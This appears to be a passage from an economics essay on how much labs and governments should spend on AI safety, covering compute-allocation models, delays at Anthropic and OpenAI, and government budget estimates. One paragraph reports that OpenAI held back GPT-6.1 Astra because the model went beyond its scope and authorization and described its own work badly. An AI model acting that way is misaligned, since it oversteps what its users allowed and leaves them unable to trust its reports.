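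Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to compare these alternatives in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026). The paper's model comes from an October paper on when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development.

### One stock of chips, three uses

Gan models a single AI lab that starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts. With the starting split, this period lasts 18 months, and the lab's compute doubles every six months.

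Capability rises at the pace

φ × √(research share × total compute)

where φ is how productive research is with the lab's current model. It grows tenfold over the period, since better models do research faster. The square root means that extra chips help less and less. If the lab halves research's share, the pace initially drops by 29%, and the period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. If no catastrophe has happened yet, the hazard (roughly, the chance of one in the next month) is

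(state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

*State risk* comes from running a model of a given capability, so it accumulates over time. *Step risk* comes from training a more capable model, so it depends on how far the lab advances, however long that takes. Safety knowledge scales both down. If safety research gets 5% of compute, the lab takes about eight months to learn enough to halve all later hazard. Tripling that share shortens this only to about six months. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab can learn from watching the models it already runs, and that the other half has the same diminishing returns as capability research.

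A regulator chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Gan caps the service customers can lose at 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the lab.

### Customers or capability research

The formula for the pace of capability doesn't include the chips that serve customers, so the lab can move those chips to safety work and still reach every level of capability on schedule, while customers get less service. If the lab takes chips from capability research instead, every later model arrives late and the period ends later.

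Delay both lowers and raises risk. The lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer there, exposed to state risk. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge has more than five times the effect of the extra exposure, so taking a point of compute from research lowers the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers.

But customers lose from delay too. They wait longer for better models, and perhaps for more chips. When the period ends, the lab no longer needs capability research, which frees about half of its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share of the compute rises from 45% to 95%, and each month of delay postpones that increase. If they can't use any of it, perhaps because the lab built the chips' data centres for training, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less from delay.

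The table shows what happens when the lab moves one more percentage point of compute into safety. The starting split is 50% for research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers, whose share has already fallen by nearly ten points. Service is in Gan's index units, and hazard is the total over the period.

| Source of the extra point | Service lost | Hazard avoided per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
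| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can use none of them | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers are the cheaper source if they can use all the freed chips, and research is cheaper if they can't use any. The answer changes when customers' share after the period is 63.5%. Gan values service by its square root, so finishing raises its value by

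√(customers' share after ÷ customers' share before) − 1

Research is the cheaper source if this increase is below 34.3%. Customers have 35.2% before the end, and 35.2% × 1.343² is about 63.5%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much each extra unit of service is worth, which Gan chose rather than measured. If extra service lost its value more slowly (an exponent of 0.75 instead of the square root's 0.5), the threshold would fall to 42.9%, and taking chips from customers would do less harm than taking them from research in both cases. With an exponent of 0.25, the threshold would be 239.9%, which no share can reach, so taking chips from research would always do less harm. The threshold also rises with the amount of service the regulator is willing to sacrifice, because losing another chip hurts customers more when they have few left.

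Gan also treats the growth of compute as given. But customers' payments help fund next year's chips, so a lab that gave customers less compute would probably have fewer chips for research later. Taking compute from customers might still delay capability gains.

### From 75% to 51%

With capability research held at 50% of compute, the regulator can keep safety at 14.8% throughout, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Giving up the same amount of service earlier works better. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, and cuts the chance to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Moving a given share of compute out of service also sacrifices less early on, because the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. Letting the regulator cut capability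 research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point.

These results follow from assumed risks. The 75% chance of catastrophe is again the AI Futures Project's figure, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that chance to 40%. If the pause would cut it only to 50%, the best schedule leaves a 58% chance, and if the pause would cut it to 30%, a 43% chance. Gan also runs the model from a 25% chance, which falls to 14%, but assumes that the pause reduces the hazard in the same proportion, so this run isn't independent evidence that safety research works.

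The model also doesn't calculate how much to spend on safety. Gan picks the 11.5% limit and asks how best to use it. Someone must still decide whether a 24-point cut in the chance of catastrophe (or 11 points if the risk starts at 25%) is worth giving up about two months of service. Almost anyone who accepted those numbers would say yes, so a critic who thinks a lab like this spends too much on safety would have to dispute them, probably starting with the productivity of safety research.

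### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Gan uses Anthropic's prospectus to ask where a real company should find extra compute for safety. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. In Gan's model, once capability research has more than 64% of compute, it is a better source than serving customers, however many freed chips customers can use, because taking one percentage point from such a large share causes little delay. Gan concludes from these accounts that Anthropic should find extra safety compute by slowing capability research.

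The margin is smaller than it looks, because the 73% includes free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude, and safety research. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's highest estimate for free access leaves 66%. Also subtracting the 4% of all compute that may have gone to safety leaves about 62%, which still includes some internal use of Claude that may be unrelated to capability research. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below 64%.

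Gan's conclusion would probably still hold at a share of 62%. Results for nearby shares suggest a threshold of around 90% in that case, so customers would be the cheaper source only if they could use nearly all the freed chips. At a share of 50%, the answer would depend much more on how many of those chips customers could use.

Gan also infers from the prospectus that Anthropic values using another chip for research more than the revenue that chip would earn from customers, since the company keeps most of its compute for uses other than serving customers even though demand has exceeded supply. Part of the research's value to Anthropic comes from staying ahead of rivals, so the research that extra safety work displaces may be worth less to society than to the company.

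### People who would die waiting

Gan counts only lost services as the harm from delay, which leaves out patients who would die before AI could cure them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die without an enormous medical advance, so developing superintelligence could raise their life expectancy even if it is dangerous.

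In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. Someone who expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence, and 1,400 more if they survive its launch, gains on average if the chance of survival is above 40/1,400, or about 3%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable, because this model doesn't account for who gains and who loses, or for whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth.

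The 97% also compares launching with never launching, whereas a developer deciding how much safety work to do usually chooses between launching now and launching later. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about 0.08 points. The length of the lives at stake hardly affects this comparison, because people who die during the delay lose the same long future as people who die in the catastrophe.

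So the argument depends mostly on how fast waiting makes AI safer. Bostrom's more detailed models include safety progress, discount later benefits, and allow for a better quality of life with superintelligence. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This plan is compatible with a lot of safety spending, because a lab that moved compute from customers to safety, as in Gan's model, could do much more safety work without delaying capability.

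In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. Counting future generations would make delay much easier to justify, since a catastrophe would deprive all of them of their lives and a year's wait would not. He says in the opening note that deciding on the best timeline overall would mean weighing other important factors. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the paper objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Apparently it was Bostrom who replied, declining to defend counting only existing people as the correct view but saying he thought it might form part of a more plausible one.

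In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom says that arguing for faster AI development is abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's calculation counts, and at 58 he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His fear illustrates what a calculation about averages leaves out, though it doesn't refute the calculation. The people facing the gamble haven't agreed to it and may not want to take it.

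### When waiting is dangerous

Delay can also increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan reports that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show how faster technological development can lower total risk when remaining at the current level of technology is itself dangerous. If the state risk is 1% a month, a lab that takes 18 months to get through a dangerous period faces a total risk of about 17%, and one that takes 24 months faces about 21%. Spending more on safety by slowing research would then increase the total risk, unless the lab learned enough in the extra six months to offset the increase.

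Trammell and Aschenbrenner study only the speed of technology, while Gan lets the lab choose between safety and capability. In Gan's model, slowing research lowers the hazard if safety research is more than 16.3% as productive as the baseline assumes. Below that level, the extra months of exposure outweigh the extra knowledge. Moving chips from capability to safety can still help, but only because safety researchers learn something by using them. Otherwise, the move would increase the danger.

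### Safety work that speeds up capability

To represent capability spillovers, Gan assumes that a chip used for safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as one used for capability research. Suppose the lab raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 15% by taking compute from customers. The effective share behind capability research rises from 51% to 53%, because a fifth of the added safety compute counts towards it. By Gan's formula, the period ends about a week early.

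With a spillover this small, the extra safety work is still clearly worthwhile. If the lab keeps research at 50% and safety at 14.5%, the spillover raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.1% to 58.7%. A regulator who knew about the spillover could move more chips from research to safety for the same loss of service, because safety research would make up for some of the lost capability progress. In Gan's calculation, this would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 53%.

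That plan needs a regulator who can make the lab do less capability research. Without one, a developer in a race might keep both the safety findings and the extra speed. The harm also depends on the project. If a new training method avoids $30 million of expected loss but adds $40 million by bringing forward a capability, society is better off without it, even if the developer budgets for it as safety work. If the method also saves lives by speeding up medical research, society could be better off with it.

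Safety research can also speed up AI deployment by making people more willing to use it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder is surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

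For example, suppose a careful developer would launch at a 2% risk and a reckless one at 10%. The risk is now 20%, so both are waiting. A new technique that cuts the risk to 10% lets the reckless developer launch at once, before anyone can reduce it further. If the technique cut the risk to 1% instead, both could launch and everyone would be safer. The argument therefore counts most against partial fixes that make a dangerous system look safe enough to launch, and least against tests that reveal dangers, because a frightening result should make even the reckless developer wait.

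Amodei acknowledges a similar tension for a whole company. He thinks that a company with safer practices has more influence on its competitors' practices if it is in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. To keep this extra influence on safety, the company has to do enough capability research to stay ahead.

### A shortage of able researchers

When able researchers are scarce, the amount of additional work an extra dollar buys depends on how many people higher pay attracts. If 10% more pay brings in 5% more researchers, about a third of a small budget increase pays for additional work, and the rest goes into higher pay. If 10% more pay brings in 20% more researchers, the share that pays for additional work is about two thirds. In general, this share is e/(1 + e), where e is the percentage increase in researchers for each 1% increase in pay. Recorded safety spending would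 rise by the same amount in either case.

A frontier developer can partly avoid bidding up pay by moving its own staff to safety work. According to Mathur, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects before it announced the transfer of more than 100 others. The first group came mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training (the long first stage of training) and inference (running finished models). The later group includes senior technical team leaders.

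These moves suggest that people outside the existing group of safety researchers can do at least some of the work. An engineer who knows how to run a secure computing cluster can probably be useful within weeks. Finding a new way to detect deception in a model may require years of experience, so the shortage of people for that kind of research could remain severe. New arrivals also need supervision, which takes time from already scarce researchers.

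An independent safety group has no capability teams to draw staff from, so it has to recruit people through pay or its mission. The staff shortage is therefore a stronger argument against giving such a group a sudden large grant than against moving a developer's existing staff to safety work.

### Delays that leave no safety entry

A company can also delay model development to work on safety. Anthropic decided to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and to improve alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses any newly trained, frontier-advancing model in research on more capable models.

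Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same delay also sets back progress more when development is faster. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay in late 2026 lost about as much progress on those tasks as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

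None of this creates a safety expense. Anthropic pays its staff and most of its chip bills whether or not it trains the new model, and other teams can use some of the chips in the meantime. Some related work does cost money, such as the restricted computing clusters that Mathur describes and the repair of more than 18,000 internal security flaws. But the largest cost may be the revenue lost because the next model arrives later, which accountants don't record.

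By a rough calculation, that loss could be about $530 million in sales for Anthropic if its next model would raise revenue by 10% and reaches customers six weeks late. This estimate uses Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was $11.56 billion. The loss would be more than the $356 million of compute that the company's safety research may have used in half a year. The 10% is only a guess, though, and Anthropic might make up some of the lost time before release.

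Anthropic has also been holding back finished work. Scripps News reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so safety and security could keep up, while continuing to update existing ones. Gan notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions delayed releases and limited early access to models.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. The company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

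OpenAI would normally have recorded the cost of training GPT-6.1 as research spending whether or not it released the model. It may have used some of that work in GPT-6.2, so it would be wrong to count the whole training bill as a cost of safety. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then describes its work badly. It might therefore have made the same decision even if the model had posed no danger to anyone else.

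## Judging a government's budget

The usual argument for governments funding safety work that companies neglect is that governments are supposed to consider harm to everyone. Although governments publish their budgets, it is hard to tell how much any of them spends on AI safety. Estimates of how much a government should spend range from zero to more than a fifth of GDP.

### What governments spend

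The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models and researches safeguards, probably has the largest budget of any body of its kind. The department responsible for it allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year for the following four years (DSIT, 2025). Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, reports that AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Adding the two figures would be a mistake, because the £240 million is four years of funding at £60 million a year.

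In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not state how many years the money covers. The money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over three years, or to £80 million if spread over six.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, according to two unofficial sources, the Mint column and Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Congress may increase this. In June the House Science Committee advanced a measure to put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced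 by House Science* (2026). A House bill proposes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

An authorization only permits Congress to provide money later. The money comes from an appropriations bill. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft of the 2027 bill for the Commerce Department, which houses the center. Using the $100 million in a comparison would credit the center with ten times its reported budget.

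The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy and has no accounts of its own. The department pays for the office's staff and projects out of broader budgets. The office both enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI, so estimating its safety spending would require dividing joint costs, as with a developer's training runs.

Public research programmes are larger but harder to classify. Britain's main research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The government's examples of UKRI's AI work include finding faults on railways and analysing brain scans, so a large part of the money is probably for making AI useful. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) has headings for agency-wide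 investments in AI and in secure cyberspace but not for AI safety, so any safety grants would come under other headings.

| Public money | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | Testing advanced models and researching safeguards |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Evaluating advanced models |
| UKRI's AI funding | £1.6 billion over four years | AI research and its uses |
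| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | £220 million in 2026/27 | High-risk research in many fields |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | £100 million over an unstated period | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Two cyber-defence projects (UK) | £130 million over an unstated period | Using AI to strengthen cyber defences |

The total of these rows would mean very little, because some cover one year and others cover four, and a laboratory that uses AI to detect viruses would be worth having even if AI were harmless. The total could also count some money twice. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million grant programme that AISI runs, and some or all of that money may already be in AISI's budget.

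Even a total that a government announces may include private contributions. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the October package at around £600 million, but Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists public items that add up to only £415 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are also offering up to £200 million of credits for using their models, so the £600 million probably includes those credits. The credits may save scientists £200 million in fees, but the companies pay only for the computing needed to run the models. AISI's £120 million is about a fifth of the £600 million.

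### Putting a price on a small risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much a government should spend. It starts from the *value of a statistical life*, which US agencies put at around $10 million when they write safety rules. This value reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death.

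At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so an average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid the risk. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how well the spending works.

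He supports this with the example of Covid-19. The United States "spent" about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Most of that 4% was economic activity that people gave up, for example by staying home, rather than public money.

The Covid comparison shows that a rich country will bear large costs to avoid deaths, but it is weak evidence of the right amount to spend on AI safety. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount even for Covid. The 0.3% also covers people who died despite the precautions, while the benefit of the 4% was the deaths that were avoided. People also knew that keeping away from others would slow the virus, whereas no precaution against dangerous AI is as well understood.

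### Jones's model

In the model, a person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk from AI, x. At the end of a period of, say, ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of their life, and β discounts the future slightly. The best choice satisfies the *first-order condition*

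u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

This is the usual marginal test applied to a whole country. The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much that dollar would lower the risk if spent on reducing it, multiplied by the value of the life at stake.

Jones rearranges this condition to find s, the share of income to spend:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. At $56,000 of consumption per person per year, $10 million is about 180 years' worth. Jones thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01 and takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least about 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

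For more exact results he needs a curve linking spending to risk. He uses the one from the Alder, Birch and Cedar example, but adds a minimum below which money can't push the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of that removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on reducing it. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

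With these numbers the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, and changing one assumption at a time moves it a good deal:

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
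| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care somewhat about a future generation | 29.5% |

As with the appliance maker's databases, more effective spending can lower the best budget, here to 12.5%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Zero is the best budget when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The baseline's best budget falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

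The 8.1% is an average of the best budgets across runs, each chosen with knowledge of how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which run matches its situation. The average may not be the best choice for that government, so it isn't a recommended budget.

Jones has stated his conclusion with varying confidence. He wrote in the January 2025 version that investing at least 1% of GDP a year "is optimal" in most scenarios, and in the March version that such spending "can be justified". In slides from August, he called it straightforward to justify a third of 1%, or $100 billion. In his January 2026 interview with Gilson, he returned to at least 1%, or more than $310 billion a year.

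### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result, that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation that opens the paper. That budget would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, or about a quarter of the cost.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones's curve calculates the budget's effect from ten years of spending, but his first-order condition appears to compare that effect with only one year of lost consumption. The January, March and August versions all use the same calibration.

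If we count the cost in all ten years, the first dollar is worth spending only when

−ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × (value of a life ÷ yearly GDP per person)

is more than 1. At the baseline this is 0.69 × 0.5 × 1% × 118, or 0.41. The first dollar would buy 41 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget would be zero. Averaged over the ranges in Jones's main simulations, the figure is 56 cents.

Government spending may still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else at the baseline, the first dollar buys safety worth about $2.04. Jones's case for very large budgets may well hold after the correction, but only for people who think the risk is at least a few percent or that spending reduces it more effectively than he assumes. A 1% risk and his baseline assumptions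 are no longer enough to support it.

Counting people in other countries would also help his case. At the baseline, spending a year of US GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. With about 8 billion people in the world, this would save 20 million lives on average, at roughly $1.6 million each. A government that valued everyone's life at $10 million would consider this well worth the money, although Americans would be paying mostly to protect foreigners.

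### Starting from a list of projects

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also use the value of a statistical life, but they start from particular measures and what these would cost. They consider a decade of US government spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety and governance. The calculation goes as follows:

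1. The measures cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
2. They lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
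5. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs by about 60% on Shulman and Thornley's deliberately unfavourable assumptions. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

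The conclusion depends mostly on the second step, the estimate of how much the plan would lower the risk. On the unfavourable assumptions, the plan breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and nobody has measured whether it would. Shulman and Thornley rely on judgement instead. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

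The evidence is better for pandemics. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 happen roughly once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures are expected to cost. There is no similar record for AI disasters. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the plan, about 3% of its itemised cost, so the plan as a whole could be worth its cost even if the AI part achieved nothing.

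That $10 billion comes to $1 billion a year, a hundred times CAISI's reported budget. But 1% of GDP, which Jones thinks is justified in most of his scenarios, is more than 300 times that $1 billion. Both calculations value lives in much the same way. Their results differ so widely because Shulman and Thornley estimated the cost of a set of proposals, while Jones asked how much spending would be worthwhile under an assumed relationship between spending and risk. Someone who thinks the US government spends too little on AI safety can cite either, but they support very different increases.

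The two also disagree about how much spending would reduce risk. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower risk by at least 22 times as much, although their estimate covers three dangers instead of one.

A government can spend the right amount for its own people and still spend too little for the world. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so if it valued a life at the same amount and counted only its own citizens, it would reject many projects that the United States would accept.

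### The thousandfold claim

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) turns Jones's result into a much-simplified claim about funding. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, are a factor of 1,000. The post puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. It reads Jones as supporting US spending of 1–8% of GDP, which it converts to $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the world total. The $1.5 trillion figure is an arithmetic slip, since 8% would be about $2.3 trillion if 1% is $290 billion.

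The $100 million is now out of date. Anthropic's safety research may have used $356 million of compute in the first half of 2026, by the rough estimate from its prospectus. Doubling that for a full year and adding AISI's £60 million gives about $0.8 billion. Jones's 1% of GDP is still around 390 times this sum. Counting all spending by developers, governments and donors would narrow the gap further. But the comparison leaves out what countries other than the United States should contribute.

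The claim also depends on the risk being large enough, which expert opinion supports. A 1% risk is, if anything, low compared with the survey's median.

A commenter on the post asked why a life should be valued at $10 million when charities in poor countries can save one for about $5,000. The author replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the higher figure and count American lives. This is a fair defence of Jones, because the $10 million is what Americans would pay to avoid a death, while the $5,000 is what it costs to prevent one somewhere else. But the objection is still a good one for a donor, or for a government deciding how to use its foreign aid, because they can choose the cheaper way to save lives.

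The weakest premise is how much risk the money would remove. Jones assumed wide ranges for ξ and φ rather than estimating them from evidence about safety research. A government can use his model to work out what a given reduction in risk is worth, but not to find out what would produce that reduction.

Even if Jones is right about the share of GDP, that share doesn't identify which projects to fund. At $1 million per researcher per year, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 people. Olson counted 373 full-time safety workers at four leading developers. A government couldn't multiply that workforce by 800 in a few years, and most of the early money would go into higher pay or poor work.

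A country could give up 1% of GDP in other ways, though. Jones's slides suggest slowing AI development down and concentrating on narrow AI, for instance in medical research. Most of the cost would then be lost output, as with Covid-19, and very little would appear as safety funding. Comparing Jones's percentage with research grants therefore sets everything a country might sacrifice for safety against one small part of what it already does.

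### Do pessimistic assumptions still justify more?

Defenders of the claim can accept most of this and reply that present budgets are so small that the details hardly matter. In every case in the table of Jones's results, the best share of GDP to spend is above 5%. Even if those shares were a hundred times too high, the right budget would still be billions of dollars a year, compared with the $10 million that CAISSI gets.

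We can't allow for pessimism by dividing 8% by a hundred, because the model's best budget falls steeply to zero as its assumptions get worse, and a small budget is best in hardly any cases. Pessimistic assumptions about a few parameters at once put us among the third of runs in which Jones finds that the best budget is zero, and counting the cost in all ten years would add many more such runs.

The reply is much better for a modest increase. Suppose the US government is considering another $1 billion. At $10 million a life, the money has to save 100 Americans on average to be worth spending, which means lowering the chance that everyone dies by about one in 3.3 million. If that chance is 1%, the money has to reduce it by one part in 33,000. I find it hard to believe that the best billion dollars' worth of unfunded testing, security and research would do less than that.

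Jones's baseline curve does imply less, but he fixed its shape by guessing the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. The first billion dollars, spent on the most promising work, would probably do more good per dollar than that curve allows. A sceptic could answer that the same low threshold would justify spending on almost any danger that might kill everyone, and that badly chosen safety work can increase the risk by speeding up capabilities. These objections are good reasons to compare projects carefully, but they do little to justify a budget of $10 million.

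So the very low bar supports spending some billions if there are enough good projects to fund, but not $310 billion, because the last of those billions would pay for much less promising work than the first.

### Rules as effort outside the budget

Governments can also make rules that require others to pay for safety work. Suppose a law requires five developers to spend $200 million each on testing, and a regulator spends $20 million enforcing it. The public budget shows $20 million, but the country spends $1.02 billion on safety. Another government that spent $300 million running similar tests itself would appear to make fifteen times the effort, while buying less than a third as much testing.

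The EU's AI law works partly like the first case. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, at their own expense. Most of this cost is not in the AI Office's budget, so comparing the Office's spending with AISI's would show very little about whether the EU or the UK does more.

Compliance costs can mislead too. If the five developers would have spent $150 million each without the law, the law adds only $250 million of testing. If the required tests are useless, the full $1 billion brings no benefit. A government that wanted to look committed could write expensive rules as easily as it could announce large grants.

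A tax would make the budget even harder to interpret. Jones raises the idea of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax might reduce danger by making large training runs more expensive, even if the government spent none of the revenue on safety. The budget would then show income from a safety policy rather than spending on one.

Staff and authority can also move without the money moving. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, closer to its decisions on AI. Their influence might then grow even as their salaries left the center's budget. According to Head Topics, CAISSI has also stopped publishing its safety assessments and has no permanent leader. If so, its $10 million may buy the public less than it did a year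 ago, and raising it to $100 million wouldn't by itself fix this.

### When public money replaces private money

Public spending can also overstate what a government adds. *Crowding out* happens when a company uses a grant to pay for research it would have done anyway and spends its own money on something else. But public money can attract private money, for example when a publicly funded discovery gives companies something worth developing.

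DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money draws in £2 of private research on average. If this applied to AISI, its £60 million a year would bring another £120 million from companies. But DSIT's figure covers all research, and the department has an interest in defending its budget. The extra private research could also be on AI capabilities, in which case a high ratio would not mean more safety research.

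Studies disagree about which effect is stronger. David, Hall and Toole (2000) reviewed 35 years of evidence in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* and found that about a third of the studies reported public money replacing private money. They considered the findings ambivalent overall, partly because many studies hadn't clearly specified what they were comparing.

Governments don't award grants at random, which makes it hard to measure how grants affect private spending. A promising company may both win more grants and spend more of its own money, which would make the grants look more effective than they are. Scott Wallsten tried to correct for this in a 2000 study of US grants to small technology firms, and concluded that the grants replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. By contrast, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Moretti, Steinwender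 and Van Reenen, found that when public research funding for an industry rose by 10%, private research rose by 5–6%. It used changes in defence research funding, which governments often make for military reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects.

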